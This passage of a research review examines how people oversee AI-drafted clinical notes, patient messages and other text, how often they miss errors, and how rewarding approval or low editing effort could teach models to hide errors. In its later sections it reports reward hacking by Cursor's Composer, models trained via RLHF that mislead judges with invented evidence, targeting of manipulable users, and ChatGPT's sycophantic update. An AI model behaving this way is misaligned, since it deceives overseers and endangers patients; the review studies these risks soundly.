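Two further studies make it doubtful that readers would correct for the distortion. In one, 802 readers could each pass up to 20 pence to a paragraph's author in the hope of getting more back, and they gave authors of AI-assisted paragraphs 1.56 pence more on average. In the other, with 7,996 participants, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human-written ones did. Both differences were larger where the AI had distorted most, at 2.49 pence and 2.87 points. Where it had distorted little, readers gave only 0.58 pence more, and the AI-assisted paragraphs were no more persuasive than the human-written ones.

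#### How this differs from a factual error

A distorted opinion is like a factual error because the approved text gives readers a false belief. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers and found that AI had made the impressions less accurate.

Factual errors are easier to correct than exaggerated opinions, though. A wrong dose appears in one place, conflicts with a record the editor can check, and takes a few keystrokes to fix. An exaggerated opinion can run through a whole paragraph in which no single sentence is false. Writers can check it only against their own view, which may shift as they read, and toning it down means rewriting. Someone who let an exaggeration pass might well have corrected a wrong date. The participants also had little at stake, and Röttger and colleagues note that people may edit more carefully when their personal or professional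 interests depend on the text.

### More complete and slightly less accurate

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), a New York University study, comes closer to addressing factual error. Ten residents, who are doctors in specialist training, edited summaries of 100 hospital stays. Each stay had one summary by AI and one by the patient's own clinicians, and the residents didn't know which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. They were told to make it complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations, meaning invented or wrong entries.

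The residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI summaries and 44.8% in the clinicians' summaries. The difference came mainly from additions, which averaged 197 characters for the AI summaries and 359 for the clinicians', while deletions were about the same for both. The AI's fuller drafts saved the residents typing, as the cost model would predict.

Senior physicians then compared the edited versions, also without knowing where each had come from. On a scale from −10 to 10, they rated the AI-based summaries 3.00 points better on completeness and 0.98 points worse on confabulations. They saw no difference in confabulations in 129 of the 200 comparisons. The clinicians' version was better in 52, though usually only slightly, and the AI-based version was better in 19.

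The finished AI-based texts were more complete and slightly less accurate, and they had taken less editing. This result would be expected if the residents let errors through when a draft was complete, but it doesn't show what they preferred, because nobody asked them. The physicians rated only the edited versions, so the residents may have overlooked the errors or run out of time to fix them. Small and colleagues acknowledge that three minutes may have been too short. The AI used models from 2023 and worked from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order.

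When Small and colleagues added up the physicians' scores for all four qualities, they found no significant difference between the two versions. The total gives a point of completeness the same weight as a point of accuracy, so the AI's advantage in completeness more than made up for its extra confabulations. A developer who used the total as a reward would adopt that weighting, even if no physician would accept it.

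### Overseers who want less text, or catch the errors

The same residents' edits also suggest that people don't always want fuller drafts. They cut the AI summaries from 282 words to 237 on average and deleted twice as many characters as they added. They had been instructed to keep the text concise, which may explain some of the cutting. But medical students also criticised one AI scribe's long, rigidly structured summaries, though they found it useful and easy to use, according to *The Impact of AI Scribes on Streamlining Clinical Documentation*, a review of earlier studies. When they edited, they often removed irrelevant text as well as adding context.

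Clinicians also make many factual corrections. In the notes that Guo and colleagues examined, clinicians made 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions. Some of these edits added detail that a medical specialty requires, while others corrected facts or condensed the text. For example, clinicians removed symptoms that weren't part of the patient's current problem. People who cared only about completeness would have little reason to remove them.

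Some omissions in AI drafts may not bother doctors much. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one confabulation. When six physicians wrote notes by hand, they left out the item the AI had omitted in 21 of 36 notes. The confabulation described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in, though one error is far too few to estimate a detection rate.

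Other clinicians do report omissions as a problem. Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, analysed posts about AI scribes in four Reddit communities for clinicians. Contributors described omissions, hallucinations and statements attributed to the wrong speaker. These complaints don't show which fault a clinician would rather find in a draft. The contributors were also self-selected, and the researchers did not verify that they were physicians.

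Editing records alone can't show what overseers prefer. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* excluded 138,196 notes that had no recorded edits. Clinicians might have used those notes as they were, ignored them, or changed them later in the health-record system, where the study couldn't track edits. For notes that did have recorded edits, the study couldn't separate necessary corrections from stylistic changes. A developer training on the same records would face the same problems, and could easily mistake an abandoned draft for one that needed no edits.

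## How many errors survive the proofreading?

A preference for complete drafts does harm only if the overseer misses errors in those drafts. In the cost model, this depends on d, the share of wrong statements that the overseer notices.

To measure d, researchers have to know where the errors are. They can plant errors in the drafts, or ask other experts to look for them independently. A log of edits isn't enough, because it contains only the errors that someone noticed. Few studies of overseers establish where the errors are, and those that do report detection rates for single errors ranging from 1 in 13 to 5 in 6.

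### Errors planted in replies to patients

In 2025, Biro and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests, which Medical Economics described in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Twenty primary-care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. One had a typo in a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

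No more than 35% of the 20 physicians detected any given error. Only five noticed the ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four errors, and each of the other 19 sent at least one reply with an error in it.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any changes. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% of the physicians must have edited the draft without correcting the error.

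Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. The patients were fictitious, though. All 20 physicians also worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have overlooked the blood clot when writing a reply unaided.

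### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and to disregard evidence against it. Researchers described it first in aviation and later in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of how large the bias is. In that experiment, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard diagnostic categories. For each image, they saw a category that a new AI product had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

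| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. But each suggestion was a single category, which they could reject without rewriting anything. The review found no study that directly tested whether fluent AI-written text makes the bias stronger, which is the most important question for drafts.

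Experts can do much better when finding errors is their only task. For *RadMatch* (2026), a method for evaluating radiology reports, four radiologists marked the errors in reports that contained between zero and seven planted ones. They logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in reports with three or four, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. That is roughly 87%, 77% and 70% of the planted number, using the middle of each range, though some of the logged errors may not have been planted ones. The radiologists rarely raised false alarms, logging three errors in 32 readings of reports with none planted.

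These radiologists weren't approving the reports for use, but that may not explain the whole gap, because the reports also differed from the replies in Biro and colleagues' study. The gap still suggests that experts can detect more than 35% of errors.

Translation gives a result in between. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) tracked errors in machine translations of specialised texts as two groups corrected them, one of translators and one of experts in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with language.

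| | Translators | NLP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors corrected | 194 (54%) | 255 (72%) |
| Machine errors changed but still wrong | 33 (9%) | 30 (8%) |
| Machine errors left alone | 131 (37%) | 68 (19%) |
| New errors in passages that had been correct | 26 | 33 |

The NLP experts changed more of the text than the translators did, which helped them catch more errors but also gave them more chances to introduce errors into correct passages. They had introduced a quarter of the errors in their finished translations, compared with about a seventh for the translators.

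### Radiology drafts with planted errors

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) found no sign that planted errors made the final reports worse. One radiologist and two trainees wrote reports on 20 chest scans. They wrote half of their reports by editing a simulated AI draft and the other half by starting from the standard template for a normal scan. The researchers planted one to three errors in the drafts for half of the cases.

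An independent radiologist then counted clinically significant errors in the signed reports. Reports written with AI drafts averaged 0.27 errors and those written with the template averaged 0.38, a difference that was not statistically significant. The drafts cut the median time per report from 573 seconds to 435.

The 30 AI-assisted reports therefore had about eight significant errors in total. If half of those drafts contained planted errors, there were 15 to 45 to find, so the readers probably removed many of the serious ones. But Acosta and colleagues give no detection rate. Some planted errors may have been too minor to count as significant, and the readers may have introduced some of the eight themselves.

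The study also used software that highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, which would make invented abnormalities easier to find but not omitted ones. With three readers, the study could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy. Four of its researchers work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which one of them co-founded.

### Faults that are easy to see

How often editors catch an error also depends on the error. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, 30 beginners wrote descriptions of short videos for blind viewers, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing an AI draft. One draft for an origami lesson described a 90-degree turn of the paper as 45 degrees, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. A draft for a neuroscience lesson described a circle around the wrong part of a neuron, and two of 15 editors revised that description.

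Editors fixed a conspicuous omission more often. Both AI drafts for a cooking video left out an instruction, shown prominently on screen, to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. Five of the eight people who edited the better draft added it, but only one of the six who edited the poorer draft did, perhaps because that draft needed so many other repairs. Among people who wrote from scratch, 14 of 16 included the instruction.

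The groups are small, so the difference between 14 of 16 and five of eight could be chance. The drop to one of six is harder to attribute to chance, and it supports the suspicion that a ready-made draft can lower g, the share of gaps that overseers notice.

In the cost model, overseers favour complete drafts when gaps are easier to notice than wrong statements. That was the case here, where anyone watching could see the gap but finding the errors took careful looking. In other settings, gaps may be harder to notice than wrong statements. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reader has to recognise something that isn't there.

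The same review gives the most encouraging figure for human checking, which reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often turns its sentence into nonsense, which makes it easier to spot than a plausible false statement. Checking may therefore be less effective for language models, whose errors usually read well.

### When editing doesn't improve the draft

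An overseer can leave errors in a draft, but Google's study of g-AMIE, a diagnostic system, raises the possibility that editing can also make a good draft worse. The system interviews a patient by text chat without giving individual medical advice. It then drafts a message to the patient and a clinical note with likely diagnoses and a plan. A primary-care physician can read the whole conversation, edit the drafts, and either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

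Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, using actors as patients in 60 scenarios. The overseers were twenty physicians with supervisory experience, who were told to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. They reviewed drafts by the AI, by early-career physicians, and by a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, without knowing which came from the AI.

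The overseers accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's patient messages, with or without edits. Independent physicians assessed the diagnoses before and after editing. Across 60 scenarios, the edits improved diagnostic quality in about four (6.7%), lowered it in 13 (21.7%) and left it unchanged in 43. The physicians also judged that the overseers had not edited 43.3% of the messages appropriately.

That last figure is not a rate of surviving errors, because an edit could be judged inappropriate for making a harmful change as well as for missing a needed one. The judgment may also reflect a difference of opinion. Vedadi and colleagues point out that the overseers had no specific training for the task, and that overseers and raters may have had different uses for the note in mind, such as continuing care or billing.

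There was also less to improve in g-AMIE's drafts. In an automated comparison with the known answers, its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career physicians. Changing a diagnosis that is already right can't improve it. Consistent with this, overseers' edits improved diagnostic quality more often in the human drafts, in 16.7% of scenarios for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 20% for the physicians.

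The overseers caught some errors. Vedadi and colleagues read through the edits and found that overseers consistently corrected confabulations. They report a confabulation rate of 12.5% for g-AMIE, compared with 14.3% to 21% for the two human groups.

 Many other edits only made the notes shorter, for example by cutting the reasoning behind a diagnosis.

Acceptance was a poor guide to accuracy. The overseers accepted 93.3% of messages from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 93.3% from g-AMIE, although g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was right more often. They could correct a message before accepting it, so this doesn't prove that they let more wrong diagnoses through. But a developer who looked only at acceptance would have rated the two sources equally.

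The emergency discharge notes in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Five of the six physicians removed the one invented procedure. But reviewers who didn't know how each note had been written rated the edited notes slightly less correct than the unedited drafts.

| Average score out of 5 | AI draft | Edited draft | Written by hand |
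|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.45 | 4.38 | 4.20 |
| Completeness | 4.34 | 4.23 | 4.03 |
| Conciseness | 3.98 | 4.23 | 4.11 |

The physicians seem to have given up a little completeness and correctness for brevity. The loss in correctness was tiny, and the reviewers agreed poorly on correctness. The loss was no longer significant when only each reviewer's first 50 cases were counted. Both the drafts and the edited notes scored higher than the notes that physicians wrote by hand, so an overseer who changed little was not necessarily careless.

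### Advice that is "not completely wrong"

In *Editing with AI* (2025), Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited an AI draft directly, and a third told the AI what to change in its draft.

The doctors who directly edited drafts changed 34 of the 144 (23.6%), close to the 23% of AI paragraphs that writers edited in Röttger and colleagues' first experiment. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks after surgery before washing their hair, but he left a draft's advice of one week unchanged because he considered it "not completely wrong". Others admitted to skipping small corrections when a draft seemed good enough.

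Doctors had a reason to leave drafts unchanged, since correcting a draft more than doubled the time it took. A draft that needed edits took 50.2 seconds on average, almost as long as writing an answer from scratch (52.0 seconds). The average over all drafts was 27.9 seconds, which implies about 21 seconds for an unchanged draft, long enough to read some 60 words.

The doctors corrected clear errors. One draft falsely assured patients that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, and both doctors who received it fixed the mistake. Another doctor flagged the advice to fast for six hours beforehand, because two hours is enough under local anaesthetic.

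Other doctors in the group then rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them. They found the directly edited answers more accurate and more complete than those written from scratch without AI, and gave fewer of them ratings that indicated harm (seven against 14). But Sharma and colleagues planted no errors and did not have the drafts rated before editing, so the share of errors that doctors caught while editing is unknown.

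Doctors' own accounts suggest that some drafts get little scrutiny. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for clinical documents at least weekly. They estimated that they checked 70.3% of its outputs line by line, but the true share may well be lower because they were judging their own diligence. Those who trusted AI more tended to check less (a correlation of −0.31), and 64.3% had come across an error that could have affected a patient.

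Everyday use can also differ from these experiments. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live trials used few of the AI-drafted replies and had to edit nearly all of those before sending them. Errors in an ignored draft can't reach patients, but the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study had to deal with a draft for every message.

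### Light editing of good drafts

A low edit rate can also mean that the drafts were good. The best evidence for this comes from a trial in five British secondary schools, described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025). LearnLM is a Google model trained for teaching, and Eedi runs a mathematics platform. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform randomly assigned them to a human tutor or to LearnLM supervised by a tutor. The supervising tutors had to revise each message until they would be happy to send it themselves.

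The 17 tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts without changes. Most of their edits had little to do with accuracy. Tutors changed the pace of the conversation in 44.3% of edits, often to let an impatient pupil move on, and the tone in 19.5%.

The pupils' results suggest that this light editing did no harm. After a session with LearnLM, 93.0% corrected their mistake, compared with 91.2% after a session with a human tutor. On the first question of the next topic, the success rates were 66.2% and 60.7%, though the difference could be anywhere from 1.4 points in the tutors' favour to 12.4 points in LearnLM's. LearnLM's task was also easier than that of most drafting systems. Its instructions included the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the right one, which left little for it to invent.

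The trial's error count is weaker evidence. The LearnLM Team report five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. All five were in the 926 drafts that someone had edited or rewritten, because tutors checked only those for errors afterwards. Any errors in the 2,691 drafts sent unchanged were not counted, so 0.1% is a minimum.

### Why a low edit rate proves nothing by itself

| Setting | Share edited | Errors caught | Errors missed |
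|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients (Biro and colleagues) | 55–65% of the faulty drafts | At most 35% for each error | At least 65% for each error |
| Machine translation, translators | Not reported | 54% corrected | 46% left or still wrong |
| Machine translation, NLP experts | Not reported | 72% corrected | 28% left or still wrong |
| Audio description, subtle errors | About 7% of the better drafts' content | 1 of 13 and 2 of 15 editors | 12 of 13 and 13 of 15 editors |
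| Emergency discharge notes | Not reported | 5 of 6 physicians, for one error | 1 of 6 physicians |
| Radiology drafts | Not reported | Unknown | Unknown; 0.27 significant errors per final report |
| g-AMIE | Not reported; 93.3% of messages accepted | Confabulations, by the researchers' reading | Unknown; 43.3% of messages not edited appropriately |
| Cataract questions | 23.6% of drafts | Some clear errors | Unknown |
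| Tutoring | 25.6% of drafts | 5 errors | Unknown; nobody audited the unedited drafts |

The last two rows have almost the same edit rate, and we can't tell from either how many errors got through. Suppose that a share q of drafts contain one error each, that overseers notice an error with probability d, and that they edit a draft only when they notice its error. The edit rate is then q·d, and the share of drafts approved with an error is q·(1 − d). An edit rate of 25% could come from a system that makes an error in a quarter of its drafts and an overseer who catches every one, in which case no errors survive. It could also come from a system that makes an error in every draft and an overseer who catches a quarter of them, in which case 75% of the drafts go out with an error.

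A high edit rate does not show that real overseers are catching errors, because they also edit for tone, length and pace. In Biro and colleagues' study, physicians edited more than half of the faulty replies but missed most of the errors.

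## What does a model learn when approval and low editing effort are the reward?

To train on the log of an edit-and-approve workflow, a developer has to turn the log into a score. The most direct choice is the negative of perceived editing effort, so a draft scores higher when its overseer spends less time on it. Unlike the edit-distance goal of Misra and colleagues, this score also counts time spent reading and looking things up.

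Training can reduce editing time by producing drafts with fewer wrong statements, fewer gaps, or errors that are harder to notice. Suppose a draft has two wrong statements, overseers notice half of such errors, and each takes 10 seconds to fix. The expected editing time is 10 seconds. Removing one error cuts this to 5 seconds, and so does disguising both so that overseers notice only a quarter of them. The reward is the same either way, but an average of 0.5 errors survive if one is removed, compared with 1.5 if both are disguised.

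This concerns the last step in the chain, from the reward to what the trained model writes.

### A missing dose

Suppose a visit note should give the dose of a blood-pressure drug, but the dose is missing from the model's source record. The model can leave a marked blank, and the overseer spends 40 seconds finding the dose in a pharmacy list. Or the model can invent a plausible dose. If overseers notice the invented dose 30% of the time and then do the same 40-second search, they spend 12 seconds on average (0.3 × 40). These numbers are hypothetical, like those in the cost model.

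If the dose is in the record, the model earns the most reward by stating it correctly, because the rater then has nothing to edit. The reward therefore favours accuracy when the model has the information, but it favours invention when the information is missing. A developer who checked only facts that were in the record would see the model becoming more accurate and miss the inventions.

The marked blank adds a lot of editing time because overseers always notice it. Leaving the dose out without a marker would add only 8 seconds on average if overseers noticed the gap 20% of the time, so this reward can also favour unmarked omissions.

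More careful overseers would shrink the advantage of inventing but wouldn't reverse it. If they noticed every wrong dose, a guess with a 10% chance of being right would cost 36 seconds on average, still less than the blank. For the blank to win, a noticed invention has to cost more than the search alone. Call the extra cost P and the detection rate d. An invention with no chance of being right is then worse than a blank only if

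d·(40 + P) > 40, or P > 40·(1 − d)/d

With d at 0.3, P has to exceed 93 seconds. With d at 0.1, it has to exceed six minutes.

### What holding back costs the model

The same arithmetic appears in research on training models to admit when they don't know. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a model has a chance p of being right, answering earns an average of 2p − 1, so it should abstain whenever p is below 50%, as *TIAR* (2026) points out. A reward that separates only correct from incorrect answers doesn't give the model this reason to abstain. In *KARL*'s (2026) pilot experiment, that kind of reward improved accuracy but eliminated abstention and led to many hallucinations.

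Training in *TruthRL* compares several answers to the same question. Over training, the share of abstentions rose when all the answers were either wrong or abstentions, and fell when at least one was correct. The model thus learned to abstain in the cases where the editing reward would teach it to make up an answer. But this method requires knowing which answers are correct, and an edit log can't provide that information.

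The code editor Cursor uses a reward with the same structure, but for acceptance instead of truth. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept with one key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, illustrates the reward they introduced in 2025 with values of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

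| Reward | Good output | Bad output | Holding back | When it pays to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TruthRL* | 1 | −1 | 0 | Chance of being right above 50% |
| Cursor Tab, simplified | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | Chance of acceptance above 25% |
| Editing cost, all errors noticed | 0 | −40 | −40 | Any chance of being right |
| Editing cost, 30% of errors noticed | 0 | −12 | −40 | Always |

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model seems mainly to have stopped showing suggestions that programmers would have rejected. Showing no suggestion doesn't lower this model's reward, even though the programmer then has to type the code. When a draft visit note contains a marked blank, however, the time spent filling it in counts against the draft.

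Cursor's coding agent, Composer, which carries out larger changes on request, also learned to make too few edits. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made. At one point, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that editing was declining and changed the reward.

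Composer also began to exploit the team's practice of discarding examples with invalid tool commands, by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Both cases make it more plausible that a model would learn the easier way to handle a missing dose.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a benchmark, so each attempted trick in effect becomes a bug report. That is a fair point about faults users notice, but an invented dose that the overseer misses produces no report. In an A/B test, in which different users get different versions, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training. Persistence is some evidence of quality in code, because faulty code may later crash or fail a test, but a visit note has no comparable test.

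### What other products reward

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, GitHub originally tuned its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, but came to realise that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also tracks how many accepted characters remain in the code, which excludes text that programmers accept and soon delete.

In GitHub's newer account, reinforcement learning rewards valid code that fits the project, stays on task and reduces manual effort. Acceptance isn't the direct training reward here, either. An early version produced overlong completions with too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary commentary.

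For a related feature that suggests the next edit, GitHub takes the reward from a large reasoning model that grades each suggestion for correctness and readability. GitHub uses acceptance later, when it tests the most promising models on a small share of real requests and decides which to release. It tried nearly thirty candidates in the summer of 2025 before one met its standard that November. Choosing a model partly by acceptance also optimises for acceptance, though much more weakly than training on it directly. If acceptance favours errors that are hard to see, this choice will tend to favour them too.

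#### Customer support at Airbnb

Airbnb trains its support model on choices that staff make while answering customers. In a pilot described in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 support agents handled more than 5,000 cases. For each case, they compared two suggested replies, recorded whether they adopted one and why, judged the documents used for the replies and flagged missing information. Airbnb then trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, using a method similar to DPO. The reward did not include edit distance, which the paper mentions only as something to measure in future.

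In a comparison directly relevant to the worry about approval, they trained one version on clear preferences alone and another on only those where the agent had also adopted the reply.

| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Clear preferences | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Clear preferences, adopted replies only | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Training on preferences alone made replies more helpful but their citations less correct, as the worry predicts. Training only on replies that agents adopted reversed the loss in citation correctness but gave up two-thirds of the gain in helpfulness. Agents may check a reply more carefully when they are about to use it. If so, approval from people who do the work could be a better signal than preference alone, and this result is the best evidence from a product against the worry.

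This evidence is limited, though. Citation correctness here measures how much the model's references overlap with those that people chose, so a reply could cite the right policy, misstate it, and still score well. Automated judges produced the helpfulness scores, and Zhao and colleagues give no margin of error for these differences.

#### Patient messages at Dartmouth

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth project, reports less editing, but it estimated the amount of editing without having anyone edit the drafts. It compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently to the same patient messages. A language model checked the draft for each sentence of the clinician's reply. Missing sentences counted as expected additions, and leftover text in the draft counted as expected deletions. The score weights the two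 equally.

The best model that Seegmiller and colleagues trained scored 0.25, and the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with special instructions, scored 0.26. They interpret these scores as a 25–26% reduction in editing. Another clinician's reply would have scored only 0.24 as a draft, so differences between clinicians, rather than errors, explain much of the mismatch.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* repeats the 26% figure and says future work will measure actual editing time. A score of 0.26 leaves about 75% of a message to change, and Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the project, warns in the article that editing that much may take longer than writing the message from scratch.

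Seegmiller and colleagues applied DPO to artificial pairs of better and worse replies, built around themes such as empathy, symptom questions and backup plans. They didn't train on logged edits or minimise this score directly. The study is still informative about missing information, because a clinician who lacks a fact can ask the patient for it. In one case, the AI suggested diet changes to a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea, and a physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant.

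Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and gave a medical assessment in 34%. Without special training or instructions, the three smaller models asked about symptoms in 2% of replies and gave an assessment in 89%. After training on the artificial pairs, they asked in 29% and gave an assessment in 28%. Training can therefore make a model ask more and assert less if someone builds the pairs to reward that. Imitation through supervised fine-tuning on 144,000 real conversations was less successful. The models gave fewer assessments (23%) but still asked about symptoms in only 2% of replies.

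Seegmiller and colleagues' score also differs from real editing because it compares the draft with a reply the clinician wrote separately. A wrong statement should therefore lower the score whether or not a busy overseer would have noticed it, so a model trained on this score would gain little by hiding errors. But the model would be penalized for including a true and useful sentence that the clinician happened not to write.

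### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing whether models learn to hide errors. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, models chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for their choice. In the other, they wrote short programs. The researchers already knew the right answers, so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

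Wen and colleagues used stand-ins for live human approval, which would have been too expensive as a training reward. They trained one version of the question-answering model against a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

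People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. They earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs not approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
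| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column is close to a detection rate, and training lowered it in all three. In the missing-dose example, a fall in that rate from 59% to 35% would cut the average editing time for an invented dose from 24 seconds to 14, so the model would gain more from inventing doses as training went on.

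Training changed the outputs, but the judges didn't put in less effort. Those who checked programs spent slightly longer on outputs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and their invented evidence more convincing. In one case, made-up statistics persuaded a judge. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test that a judge wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

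#### A failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the original paper's code cut the question-answering passages so short during training that in about 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model received no passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

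They repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but this time they gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because the model was meant to imitate people with too little time to check a long article. They defend shortening passages as common practice in popular training software.

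The critics are right that the original experiment doesn't show what ordinary training does by default, but the two results are consistent when applied to edit-and-approve workflows. The model learned to answer correctly when the passage was available; when it wasn't, the model guessed and supported its guesses with invented quotations, much as the missing-dose example predicts. The parallel isn't exact, because the replication also gave the reward model the passage, and an overseer with a full record may not read it.

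Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, without the tests on people. They found milder problems in the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Nobody appears to have repeated the tests on people with a current model.

### Feedback from users

Users can also reward a model for the wrong things. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It began withdrawing the update three days after release.

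Before the release, A/B tests suggested that users liked the new model, and most of OpenAI's own evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. A test based on approval is unlikely to reveal a fault that people approve of. A hospital that judged a retrained scribe by how little doctors edited its notes would have the same problem. However, sycophancy is a different fault from inventing a dose, and OpenAI couldn't say how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

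*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports an experiment with simulated feedback in which RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. The training also increased unverified claims, empty rhetoric, vague wording and statements that were true but misleading. On political questions, unverified claims rose by a modest 4.2%.

A model may also learn which people it can mislead. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. Training on an edit log could teach a model to do something similar if its input revealed who would review the draft. The model could then leave blanks for careful doctors and invent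 doses for hurried ones, and the difference would not show up in the average error rate.

### Would editing punish hidden errors?

None of these experiments trained a model on the work of overseers who edit the output and are then responsible for the result. Wen and colleagues had judges give one verdict on each whole output, and suggest that judges who give more detailed feedback might be harder to fool. An overseer works through the text and needs it to be right, so they may notice an error that someone giving a quick rating would miss.

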